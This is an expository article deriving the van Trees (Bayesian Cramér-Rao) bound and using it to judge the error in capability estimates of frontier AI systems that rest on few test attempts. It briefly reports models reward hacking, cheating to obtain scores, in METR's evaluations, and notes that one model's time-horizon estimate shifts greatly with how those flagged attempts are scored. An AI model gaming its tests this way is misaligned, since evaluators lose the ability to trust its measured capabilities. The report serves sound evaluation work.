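# The Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound and the error of few-sample capability estimates for frontier AI systems

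## Few-sample capability estimates and the ways to state their error

A capability estimate is a number that an evaluator infers from an AI system's test results, such as its success rate on one kind of task or its position on a fitted scale of ability. Developers and government institutes use these estimates to judge what a frontier system, one of the most capable at the time, could do if misused or left unsupervised. Many of the estimates come from ten attempts or fewer, so their error can be as large as the differences between systems that readers want to detect.

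Statisticians have several ways to state that error. The posterior distribution describes the uncertainty that remains after the results are observed. The Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound, also known as the van Trees inequality, is a lower bound on the average squared error of any estimation method. Both are calculated from the prior and the likelihood, and both produce a number on the same scale, so an evaluator can easily report one when the other is needed.

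### Why evaluators make so few attempts

A single attempt at a long task can take a system a day or more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the median solution time was 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The median costs were $168 and $429. A dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000, so money for model usage was probably not the main limit on the number of runs. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and it tested the newer model over only four days in November.

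Evaluators often have only a short time with a model before its release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. In that time, it ran a small number of evaluations and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026).

Measurement also takes human labour. For its standard measurement, METR launches six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs should take about a day, but in practice the process lasts at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks and several people must review the runs flagged for reward hacking, where a model gets the score by cheating. Experts must grade all work that no program can check. In one recent exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers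 scored each design, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Hard tasks are scarce, which is a separate problem from having few attempts at each task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost around two million dollars to make, and a benchmark by more than 60 mathematicians in which some categories have fewer than three problems. More attempts at the same few problems would give a more precise estimate of a model's success rate on them, but would leave its rate on the wider category nearly as uncertain as before.

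### How evaluators stated their uncertainty in 2026

In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (word fragments). The model finished the attack in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports spread only as a shaded band around the average number of steps, running from the worst attempt to the best. It gives no interval for the success rate of 3 in 10. The band is a poor substitute for one because it can only stay the same or widen with more attempts, while uncertainty about the success rate tends to shrink.

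AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* soon reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An earlier account by The Decoder had GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10. With ten attempts, one more or one fewer success changes the observed rate by ten percentage points. AISI again gave no interval for the range results, although on the same page it drew bands around the length of task that models complete reliably. It computed those bands by bootstrapping, or recomputing an estimate many times on random resamples of the data. By contrast, a chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint product of the British and American government testers, has 95% error bars around each model's rate of developing working exploits.

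METR estimates a model's capability by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task, then reporting the task length at which that chance is 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard method, which counts attempts flagged for cheating as failures, gave 11.3 hours with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Dropping the flagged attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR (2026) warned that the measurement depends heavily on how cheating is detected and treated. The interval of 5 to 40 hours is calculated for only one way of handling cheating, so it leaves out what may be the largest source of error.

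Some reports describe the error in words instead of giving an interval. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not use them to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because they were too easy. It concluded that the model was "likely" unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR reported the result honestly, but a reader cannot tell whether "likely" means 70% or 97%.

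### From a count to a posterior

The simplest of these cases, three successes in ten attempts, is enough to introduce the statistics. Let θ be the success rate, the unknown probability that the system succeeds on one attempt at a given task with a given set-up and token budget. If the attempts are independent and θ is the same for each, the number of successes k in n attempts follows the binomial distribution:

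P(k | θ) = C(n, k) · θᵏ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes can occur in n attempts, so C(10, 3) = 120. A system with θ = 0.3 has a 0.27 probability of exactly three successes in ten attempts. The probability is 0.13 for θ = 0.15 and 0.12 for θ = 0.5, so the count alone can't distinguish between those two systems.

Bayesian inference turns this into a statement about θ. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution for θ that expresses what was known before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data at each value of θ, then rescales the product to integrate to 1, which gives the posterior. A uniform prior, under which all rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. Updating a Beta prior adds the number of successes to its first parameter and the number of failures to its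 second. Three successes and seven failures therefore turn the uniform prior into Beta(4, 8), whose density is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷.

A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]. For Beta(4, 8) that gives

mean = 4/12 = 0.333

variance = 32/(144 × 13) = 0.0171

The posterior standard deviation is 0.131, and the central 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.11 to 0.61. If the uniform prior is reasonable and the attempts are independent, there is a 95% probability that the success rate lies in that range. The newer checkpoint's 6 successes in 10 attempts give a Beta(7, 5) posterior, with mean 0.583. If the two rates are independent, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher one is 0.90. This is decent evidence of improvement, though weaker than one might expect from a doubled score.

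Many evaluators would compute a standard error instead. With the observed rate k/n in place of θ, the usual formula is √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n], which comes to 0.145 for three in ten. It breaks down at the extremes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success in every completed run, and for GPT-6.2 Astra Constantin gives the count as 12 out of 12. The formula then yields an error of exactly zero. Under a uniform prior the posterior is Beta(13, 1), and its central 95% interval runs from 0.75 to nearly 1. (The word "completed" deserves some attention too. If a struggling model is more likely to leave a run unfinished, leaving those runs out of the count raises the observed rate.)

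Bowyer and colleagues tested how often different intervals contain the true success rate. They drew success rates from a uniform distribution, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions at each rate, and computed intervals from every data set. Intervals based on the standard error contained the true rate less often than they should, and even with 100 questions the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size. The main comparison favors the Bayesian intervals because the simulation drew success rates from the same prior they assumed, but the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that uses no prior, also did well on the same data.

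A Bayesian method can't create information, however. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, placed new models in a ranking of six known ones by computing a probability for each of the seven possible positions. The most likely position had a probability of at least 65% with 20 questions, but less than 50% with ten or fewer.

### Squared error and the best single number

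A posterior is a curve, but evaluators usually have to report one number. They usually compare possible estimates by squared error, the square of the difference between the estimate and the true value. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared error. A Bayesian averages over both the prior and the data, as if the success rate were drawn from the prior and the evaluator then ran the test.

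Under this measure the posterior mean is the best possible estimate, and the proof is short. Suppose the evaluator has seen data x. Write m for the posterior mean and a for whatever number the evaluator reports. Since θ − a = (θ − m) + (m − a), squaring and averaging over the posterior gives

E[(θ − a)² | x] = E[(θ − m)² | x] + 2(m − a) · E[θ − m | x] + (m − a)²

The middle term vanishes because the average difference between θ and its mean is zero, leaving the posterior variance plus (m − a)². The posterior variance does not depend on a, so the expected squared error is smallest when a = m. In the example, reporting the raw rate of 0.300 instead of the posterior mean of 0.333 raises the expected squared error from 0.0171 to 0.0182. An evaluator who prefers the raw rate for its simplicity therefore loses little accuracy here.

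Since the argument holds for every possible data set, it also holds on average across them. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE), the smallest MSE that any estimator can reach, is therefore the posterior variance averaged over all the results that the test might produce:

MMSE = E[Var(θ | X)]

X stands for the data before anyone has seen them.

### Fisher information and the classical bound

The MMSE is easy to compute for a success rate with a Beta prior. In more complicated models it can be very hard, and a formula that at least limits it from below becomes useful. Such formulas are built on Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probability of the data changes with the unknown quantity. The definition starts from the slope of the log-probability of the data with respect to θ. Fisher information is the average square of that slope:

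I(θ) = E[(∂ log P(X | θ)/∂θ)²]

For binomial data, the slope of the log-likelihood is (k − nθ)/[θ(1 − θ)]. The variance of k is nθ(1 − θ), so the average squared slope is I(θ) = n/[θ(1 − θ)]. For ten attempts, the Fisher information is 40 at θ = 0.5 and about 211 at θ = 0.05. When θ is near 0 or 1, a small change in θ makes a large proportional difference to the chance of the rarer outcome, so the same number of attempts can distinguish between closer values of θ.

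According to the classical Cramér-Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimator of θ is at least 1/I(θ) under mild conditions. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated tests equals the true value, whatever that value is. The raw success rate k/n is unbiased, and its variance, θ(1 − θ)/n, equals the bound.

The posterior mean is biased. Under a uniform prior, its value after k successes in n attempts is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which pulls every result towards one half. If the true rate is 0.3, ten attempts give it an average value of 0.333 and an MSE of 0.0157, below the classical bound of 0.0210. At a true rate of 0.05, the same pull raises the MSE to 0.0089, above the bound of 0.0048. The classical bound is therefore not a lower limit on the posterior mean's error. An evaluator who wants such a limit has to average over the prior as well, as the van Trees inequality does.

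### Three figures that look alike

An evaluator planning ten attempts under a uniform prior can calculate the MMSE before running the system. After k successes, the posterior variance is (k + 1)(11 − k)/(144 × 13). The uniform prior makes each of the eleven possible counts equally likely, and the average of (k + 1)(11 − k) over them is 26. The MMSE is therefore 26/1872, or 1/72. Its square root, 0.118, is the typical error to expect if the evaluator reports the posterior mean.

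A Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound is a lower bound on that expected error. Like the MMSE, it can be computed without test results, but it can be much smaller than the MMSE, so a small value is only weak evidence that the test will be accurate.

The posterior standard deviation can be computed only after the test, because it depends on the result. Three successes give 0.131, somewhat more than the 0.118 expected in advance. Ten failures would have given 0.077. Both values are consistent with the MMSE, which is an average over all eleven possible counts.

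## How the van Trees inequality works

The van Trees inequality sets a lower limit on the MMSE using two averages that an evaluator can often work out by hand. Let q(θ) be the prior density of the unknown quantity θ, which may now be a position on an ability scale as well as a success rate. Then every estimator θ̂(X) satisfies

E[(θ̂(X) − θ)²] ≥ 1 / (E[I(θ)] + I_P)

On the left is the Bayesian MSE. On the right, E[I(θ)] is the Fisher information of the whole data set, averaged over the prior. I_P is the prior information, the average squared slope of the log of the prior density:

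I_P = E[(q′(θ)/q(θ))²]

The fraction on the right is the Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound. It does not depend on the estimator, which may be biased or unbiased.

For n independent attempts, the Fisher information is n times that of a single attempt. The data term in the denominator therefore grows with every attempt while the prior term stays the same, and in a test of three or five attempts the prior may supply most of the total. For a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, the slope of the log-density is −(θ − m)/τ². The prior term is the average square of this slope, 1/τ², so a narrow prior contributes much more information than a wide one.

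The electrical engineer Harry Van Trees published the inequality in his 1968 textbook, *Detection, Estimation, and Modulation Theory*, but Marcel-Paul Schützenberger had already proposed it in a 1957 note on generalizing the Cramér-Rao inequality to Bayesian estimation. The anthology *Bayesian Bounds for Parameter Estimation and Nonlinear Filtering/Tracking* (Van Trees and Bell, 2007) reprints that note next to the relevant pages of the textbook. *On asymptotic Borovkov–Sakhanenko inequality with unbounded parameter set* (Abu-Shanab and Veretennikov, 2014) also credits Schützenberger with the original proposal but dates it to 1958.

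### The proof

Write p(x, θ) = P(x | θ)q(θ) for the joint density of the data and the unknown quantity. Its score is the slope of its logarithm with respect to θ, which splits into a part from the data and a part from the prior:

s(x, θ) = ∂ log P(x | θ)/∂θ + q′(θ)/q(θ)

The idea of the proof is to multiply the score by the estimation error, θ̂(x) − θ, and show that the product averages to 1 for every estimator.

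Take one data set x and let θ run over its range, from a to b. The product of p and s is just the derivative of p, so

∫ p(x, θ) s(x, θ) dθ = p(x, b) − p(x, a)

This is zero if the joint density falls to zero at both ends. The estimate θ̂(x) is constant for fixed x, so multiplying by it still gives zero, and summing over all data sets gives E[θ̂(X) · s] = 0. The estimator therefore drops out, whether or not it is unbiased.

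Next, put θ itself in place of the estimate and integrate by parts:

∫ θ · ∂p(x, θ)/∂θ dθ = b·p(x, b) − a·p(x, a) − ∫ p(x, θ) dθ

The terms at the ends vanish again. (If the range is infinite, θ·p must go to zero there too.) The remaining integral is the overall probability of the data set x, and these probabilities add up to 1, so E[θ · s] = −1. Subtracting this from the previous result gives

E[(θ̂(X) − θ) · s(X, θ)] = 1

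The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality now does the main work. It states that the squared average of a product is never larger than the product of the average squares. Applied to the error and the score, it gives

1 ≤ E[(θ̂(X) − θ)²] · E[s²]

The remaining quantity to calculate is E[s²]. Squaring the sum of the score's two parts and averaging gives E[I(θ)], I_P and a cross term. The cross term is zero because, at any fixed θ, the slope of the log-likelihood averages to zero. This holds since the probabilities of all possible data sets add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their sum has no slope. For a count of k successes, the slope is (k − nθ)/[θ(1 − θ)], which averages to zero because the average of k is nθ. E[s²] therefore equals E[I(θ)] + I_P, and dividing by it gives the inequality.

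Gill and Levit (1995) give essentially this proof in *Applications of the van Trees inequality* and list its assumptions. The likelihood and the prior density must be smooth enough to equal the integrals of their own derivatives (absolute continuity). The slope of the log-likelihood must average to zero at each θ, which is guaranteed if the Fisher information is continuous in θ. The prior density must go to zero at the ends of the range.

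### Why the prior density must vanish at the ends

Without the condition on the ends, the formula can give a false bound. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior, and the evaluator gets one reading of it with normal noise of standard deviation 1. A uniform density has no slope, so I_P would be 0. The Fisher information is 1, so the formula gives a bound of 1. Yet an evaluator who ignores the reading and always reports 0.5 has an MSE of only 1/12, or about 0.083.

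With a uniform prior, the proof fails at its first step because p(x, b) − p(x, a) is generally not zero, so the estimator no longer drops out. The difference could still be zero if the likelihood vanished at both ends, but the likelihood for a count of successes doesn't always do so. For example, ten failures in ten attempts have probability 1 when θ = 0. An evaluator therefore can't use the uniform prior from the three-in-ten example directly in the formula.

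A prior can also meet the condition and still give a useless bound. One example is a triangular density that rises linearly from 0 at θ = 0 to a peak at θ = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at θ = 1. On the lower half q = 4θ, so (q′)²/q = 4/θ, and its integral from 0 to 0.5 is infinite. The prior information is therefore infinite and the bound is zero, which any squared error satisfies.

The density has to leave zero more gently. One that does so is q(θ) = 2 sin²(πθ). Prior information can also be written as 4∫(d√q/dθ)² dθ, and here √q = √2 sin(πθ), so

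I_P = 8π² ∫ cos²(πθ) dθ = 4π² ≈ 39.5

An estimator's worst-case MSE is at least as large as its average under any prior, so even a statistician who distrusts priors can choose one purely to make the bound as high as possible. Tsang (2020), *Physics-inspired forms of the Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound*, shows that in a special case this search is the same problem as finding the lowest energy state in a Schrödinger equation, with the Fisher information as the potential. When the Fisher information is constant, the solution on a finite range is the sine-squared density, which has the smallest prior information of any prior on that range. On a range of length 1, its prior information is 39.5. For ten readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the Fisher information is 40, so every estimator has a worst-case MSE of at least 1/(40 + 39.5), or 0.0126.

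### The Gaussian case

With a normal prior and normal noise, the bound is exact. Let θ have prior mean m and standard deviation τ, and let each of n observations equal θ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. One observation has Fisher information 1/σ² at every value of θ, so no averaging is necessary. The prior information is 1/τ², and

bound = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

To find the MMSE, multiply the prior by the likelihood. The exponent of the product is

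−½ [(θ − m)²/τ² + Σ(xᵢ − θ)²/σ²]

The log posterior is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is normal. Its variance depends only on the coefficient of θ², which is −½(n/σ² + 1/τ²). The data affect only the posterior mean, so the posterior variance is 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²) for every data set. The MMSE is the average of this variance, so it equals the bound.

Take an ability scale on which the prior has a standard deviation of 10 points and a single run has a noise standard deviation of 20. In units of squared points:

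| Runs | Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound | MMSE | Square root of MMSE | MSE of the raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | none |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 8.9 | 400 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 7.6 | 133.3 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4 |

The bound is exact for any number of runs, including zero, so a small sample does not by itself loosen it. If the bound falls far below the MMSE in a ten-attempt test, some other feature of the model must be the cause.

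The prior in this example carries as much information as σ²/τ² = 4 runs, so it matters a great deal when there are only three real ones. The last column also shows why an evaluator can't get a Bayesian bound by averaging the classical one over the prior. The classical bound here is σ²/n for every θ, so its average is also σ²/n, and the raw average of the runs attains it. The posterior mean is biased towards m, and its mean squared error, averaged over the prior, is below σ²/n at every sample size.

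### When the bound is exact

Cauchy-Schwarz is the only inequality in the proof, so the bound equals the MSE exactly when Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality. This happens only if the error is a constant multiple of the score:

θ̂(x) − θ = c · s(x, θ) for all x and θ

The joint density is the posterior density times the probability of the data, and the latter does not involve θ. The score is therefore also the slope of the log-posterior, and the condition becomes

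∂ log p(θ | x)/∂θ = (θ̂(x) − θ)/c

Integrating over θ gives log p(θ | x) = −(θ − θ̂(x))²/(2c) plus a term that depends only on x. The posterior must therefore be Gaussian, with mean θ̂(x) and the same variance c for every data set. Since the error times the score averages to 1, c must equal 1/E[s²], which is the bound. Aharon and Tabrikian (2023), in *Asymptotically Tight Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound*, reach the same result and call this condition on the posterior restrictive.

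They also explain why the classical bound is so much easier to attain. Its proof applies Cauchy-Schwarz separately at each θ, so the multiplier c can change with θ. The raw success rate attains the classical bound in this way, since

k/n − θ = [θ(1 − θ)/n] · (k − nθ)/[θ(1 − θ)]

Here the multiplier is θ(1 − θ)/n. The van Trees inequality averages over θ as well as the data, so it allows only one multiplier for all values of θ.

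Why the posterior must be both Gaussian and equally wide for all data is easier to see if the inequality is proved in two stages. For one data set x, let J(x) be the average squared slope of the log-posterior. The argument above, applied to the posterior alone, gives

Var(θ | x) ≥ 1/J(x)

with equality only for a Gaussian posterior. Averaging over data sets, the MMSE is at least E[1/J(X)]. The average of a reciprocal is never below the reciprocal of the average, so

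MMSE ≥ E[1/J(X)] ≥ 1/E[J(X)] = 1/(E[I(θ)] + I_P)

The right-hand inequality becomes an equality only if J is the same for all data sets. The bound is therefore lower than the MMSE when the posteriors are not Gaussian or when they are sharper after some results than after others.

With no data, the sine-squared prior shows the effect of shape alone. The posterior is then the prior, so the MMSE is the prior variance, 1/12 − 1/(2π²), or 0.0327. The bound is 1/(4π²), or 0.0253. The tightness ratio, which is the bound divided by the MMSE, is therefore 0.78. It is below 1 even though there are no results for the posterior to vary with.

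A success rate never meets either condition. Its posterior can't be exactly Gaussian because the rate lies between 0 and 1, and the posterior's width depends on the result, as the ten-attempt example showed. The bound is therefore strictly below the MMSE for any success rate estimated from a count of successes.

### The choice of scale

The size of the bound also depends on the scale on which the evaluator does the calculation. Gill and Levit extend the inequality to any smooth function ψ(θ), such as the number of hours that corresponds to an ability on a logarithmic scale:

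E[(ψ̂(X) − ψ(θ))²] ≥ (E[ψ′(θ)])² / (E[I(θ)] + I_P)

The proof changes only at the integration by parts, where the derivative of ψ appears. To bound the error in hours, an evaluator can use this version with θ as the log of the hours, or treat the hours themselves as the unknown quantity. Both methods give valid bounds on the same MSE, but Tsang points out that these bounds generally differ, whereas the classical bound is the same on every scale.

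The difference can be very large. Let θ be the natural log of a task length in hours, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and take one observation of θ with noise variance 1. The target is the length itself, φ = exp(θ).

On the log scale, ψ′(θ) = exp(θ), which averages exp(½) over the prior. The Fisher information and the prior information are both 1, so the bound is (exp(½))²/(1 + 1) = e/2, or about 1.36.

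In hours, the Fisher information at φ is 1/φ², which averages to e² over the prior. The slope of the log-prior is −(1 + log φ)/φ, and its square averages to 2e². The bound is now 1/(e² + 2e²) = 1/(3e²), or about 0.045.

The MMSE is e² − exp(1.5), or 2.91. The tightness ratio is 0.47 using the log scale and 0.016 using the scale in hours. An evaluator who tried only the scale in hours might conclude that one observation could give the task length to within about 0.2 hours, when the typical error of the best estimator is 1.7 hours. It is worth trying more than one scale before quoting a bound, because the highest valid bound is the most informative.

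### From an engineer's tool to an ordinary Cramér-Rao bound

For decades, engineers used the inequality more than statisticians. The 951-page anthology by Van Trees and Bell has long parts on direction finding, synchronization and tracking moving targets, but only four papers in the part headed "Statistical Literature". One of these is by Gill and Levit, who brought the inequality to statisticians' attention in 1995.

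Their complaint was about textbooks. Authors of introductory books like to cite the Cramér-Rao bound as evidence that maximum likelihood estimates are the best available in large samples, but most estimators in practice are biased, so the classical bound does not cover them. The existing theory that deals with this properly is sophisticated and hard to learn. Gill and Levit replaced much of it with a short argument. Fix a value θ₀ and choose a smooth prior on the interval from θ₀ − H/√n to θ₀ + H/√n, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the same prior stretched over the interval from −1 to 1 has information c, the shrunken one has information nc/H². Writing I₁ for the Fisher information of one observation, the van Trees inequality becomes

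n · MSE ≥ 1 / (E[I₁(θ)] + c/H²)

As n grows, the average of I₁(θ) approaches I₁(θ₀). If H then grows, the right-hand side tends to 1/I₁(θ₀), the classical limit. A biased estimator may beat that limit at a single point, but not throughout a small neighbourhood in large samples.

They also obtained limits for harder problems, such as experiments in which researchers examine each animal once, at a random time, and learn only whether a tumour has already appeared. The worst-case MSE of an estimate of the share of animals with a tumour by a given age can fall no faster than n^(−2/3), compared with 1/n for an ordinary proportion. Halving the typical error therefore takes eight times as many animals instead of four.

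*Cramér–Rao revisited* (Lenstra, 2005) derives both the classical bound and the van Trees inequality from the fact that the hypotenuse is the longest side of a right-angled triangle. *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam* (Gassiat and Stoltz, 2024) shows that the van Trees inequality is itself a Cramér-Rao bound, but for a different unknown quantity.

Their construction has a simple reading. Suppose someone draws a true value from the prior and generates test data from it in the usual way, but then writes down the true value with a fixed amount α subtracted. An analyst sees the data and the altered value, and wants to know α. The apparent error of any estimator θ̂, meaning θ̂(x) minus the altered value, is larger than the real error by exactly α. Apart from a constant, it is an unbiased estimator of α. The Fisher information that the data and the altered value together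 provide about α, when α is zero, is E[I(θ)] + I_P. The classical bound then gives

Var(θ̂(X) − θ) ≥ 1 / (E[I(θ)] + I_P)

A location model is a family of distributions that differ only by a shift. Shifting the prior produces such a family, and when θ can take any value, the prior information is the Fisher information about the shift, as Letac (2022) notes in *The randomization by Wishart laws and the Fisher information*.

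Gassiat and Stoltz also relaxed the assumptions. Earlier proofs required the likelihood to be smooth in θ for almost every data set. Gassiat and Stoltz integrate over the data before integrating over θ, so they need smoothness mainly in an averaged sense. The prior must still vanish at any finite end of the range of θ. The relaxation makes no difference for counts of successes, because their likelihoods are polynomials in θ and meet both smoothness requirements. For such data, the condition an evaluator needs to check is that the prior vanishes at the ends.

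Because the location model limits the variance of the error, it also yields a slightly stronger inequality. The MSE is the variance of the error plus the square of its average, so

MSE ≥ (average error)² + 1 / (E[I(θ)] + I_P)

On the ability scale above, with ten runs, an estimator that is 3 points too high on average must have an MSE of at least 9 + 28.6 = 37.6. The extra term, the squared average error, does not raise the lower bound on the MMSE, because the posterior mean has an average error of zero.

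## The bound for a success rate measured in a few attempts

A count of successes with a Beta prior is a good test of the Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound because both the bound and the MMSE have short formulas. *Some Results on Tighter Bayesian Lower Bounds on the Mean-Square Error* (Bacharach, Fritsche and colleagues, 2019) lists conjugate priors, whose posteriors have the same form as the prior, among the few cases where the posterior mean is easy to find. An evaluator who has counted successes therefore doesn't need a bound, but can compare one with the MMSE to see how far off it would have been.

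In *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss*, Dytso, Fauß and Poor (2020) show that for binomial data, the bound and the MMSE both shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of attempts n grows. This is reassuring about very large tests but doesn't settle much about small ones, since a bound that was always a tenth of the MMSE would shrink at the same rate.

### The smallest achievable error

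The MMSE is the posterior variance averaged over all possible counts. One could list the counts, as in the earlier example with ten attempts, but there is a quicker way. For any Beta(α, β) distribution,

E[θ(1 − θ)] = αβ / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)]

and the variance is this quantity divided by α + β. After k successes in n attempts, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior. Its two parameters add up to a + b + n whatever k is, so

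Var(θ | k) = E[θ(1 − θ) | k] / (a + b + n)

Now average over k. The average of the posterior means of θ(1 − θ) is just its prior mean, so

MMSE = ab / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)(a + b + n)]

With n = 0 this is the prior variance. Each attempt adds 1 to the last factor, so the prior has the same weight as a + b attempts. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) likewise describes the posterior mean, (k + a)/(n + a + b), as the raw success rate after a + b additional attempts, of which a succeeded.

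Under the uniform prior, a = b = 1 and the formula gives 1/(6(n + 2)). For ten attempts that is 1/72, or 0.0139, which matches the earlier calculation. Under the Jeffreys prior, a = b = 1/2 and the formula gives 1/(8(n + 1)), or 0.0114 for ten attempts. The typical errors are 0.118 under the uniform prior and 0.107 under the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys figure is lower because that prior puts more weight on success rates near 0 and 1, where an estimate from ten attempts is more precise.

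### Information from the data and from the prior

The bound needs two averages over the prior. The Fisher information of n attempts is n/[θ(1 − θ)]. Dividing the Beta density by θ(1 − θ) lowers both of its exponents by 1, which leaves the shape of a Beta(a − 1, b − 1) density. The ratio of the two normalizing constants gives the average. Write S = (a + b − 1)(a + b − 2). Then

E[I(θ)] = nS / [(a − 1)(b − 1)]

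provided that a and b are both above 1.

For the prior information, the slope of the log-density is (a − 1)/θ − (b − 1)/(1 − θ). Squaring it produces three terms:

I_P = (a − 1)² E[1/θ²] − 2(a − 1)(b − 1) E[1/(θ(1 − θ))] + (b − 1)² E[1/(1 − θ)²]

The same trick with the exponents gives E[1/θ²] = S/[(a − 1)(a − 2)], and a matching expression with b for the last term. After cancellation,

I_P = S · [(a − 1)/(a − 2) − 2 + (b − 1)/(b − 2)] = S(a + b − 4) / [(a − 2)(b − 2)]

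Both a and b must now be above 2. The bound is one divided by the sum of the two averages:

bound = 1 / {S · [n/((a − 1)(b − 1)) + (a + b − 4)/((a − 2)(b − 2))]}

With a Beta(3, 3) prior, which is broad and centred on one half, each attempt contributes 5 units of information and the prior contributes 40. The lower bound on the mean squared error after n attempts is therefore 1/(5n + 40), which for ten attempts is 1/90, or 0.0111. The minimum mean squared error actually achievable is 3/(14(n + 6)), or 0.0134 for ten attempts.

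The 5 and the 40 agree with a calculation for symmetric Beta priors in *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem* (2018), which studies how well any method can predict a sequence of outcomes one at a time. For a Beta(α, α) prior, the average information per attempt is 4 + 2/(α − 1). In the proof, α grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This concentrates the prior around one half, where an attempt carries the least information, and so raises the lower bound on the error in a long sequence. Choosing a prior this way is appropriate for a worst-case guarantee, but not for describing a real system.

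Anyone programming the bound from the paper by Dytso and colleagues should rederive the Beta case first, because the printed version omits a factor of 1/(1 − θ) from the data term and has the wrong sign in the middle term of the prior information. For Beta(3, 3) and ten attempts, the printed formulas give a bound of 0.0069 instead of 0.0111.

### How close the bound comes

The tightness ratio depends heavily on the prior. If the evaluator expects success on a task to be rare, a plausible prior is Beta(3, 30), which has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

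| Attempts | Ratio for Beta(3, 3) | Ratio for Beta(3, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Taking square roots puts the comparison in the units of the success rate. With ten attempts and a Beta(3, 3) prior, the bound corresponds to a typical error of 0.105, while the best estimator's is 0.116. That difference would matter to few evaluators. With a Beta(3, 30) prior, the two errors are 0.029 and 0.043, so an evaluator who treated the bound as the real error would understate it by a third. Small absolute errors also matter most when successes are rare, because success rates of 3% and 9% may call for different safeguards.

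The two formulas are easier to compare when both have the form of a constant divided by n plus the weight of the prior, counted in attempts:

| Prior | Bound | MMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 3) | 0.200/(n + 8) | 0.214/(n + 6) |
| Beta(3, 30) | 0.058/(n + 60) | 0.080/(n + 33) |

The Beta(3, 30) prior has the weight of 33 attempts in the MMSE but 60 in the bound, so the bound overstates the prior's information by a factor of almost two. This matters less as attempts accumulate, which is why both ratios rise with n. The difference between the constants, 0.058 against 0.080, remains in the limit because Fisher information varies with θ, as Aharon and Tabrikian explain for Bayesian problems in general.

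Narrower priors away from the extremes give ratios much closer to 1. In simulations that compared pairs of models, Bowyer and colleagues drew one model's success rate from Beta(10, 10), Beta(20, 100) or Beta(100, 20) to test whether their intervals still worked when that rate did not follow a uniform prior. With these distributions as priors, the ratio for ten attempts would be 0.99 for Beta(10, 10) and 0.95 for the other two. But Beta(10, 10) has the weight of 20 attempts and each of the others has the weight of 120, so the bound is accurate mainly because ten attempts can't change the estimate much.

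### Why common priors give a bound of zero

The formula for the bound requires a and b to be above 2, but the priors that evaluators use most often do not meet this requirement. Near θ = 0, the Beta density behaves like θ^(a − 1) and the squared slope of its logarithm behaves like (a − 1)²/θ². The prior information therefore contains an integral of (a − 1)²θ^(a − 3), which is infinite for every a ≤ 2 except a = 1. The data term contains an integral of θ^(a − 2), which is infinite for every a ≤ 1. The same holds for b near θ = 1. If either term is infinite, the bound is zero, because it is one divided by their sum.

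For ten attempts:

| Prior | Density at the ends | Data information | Prior information | Formula | MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0 | 0.0114 |
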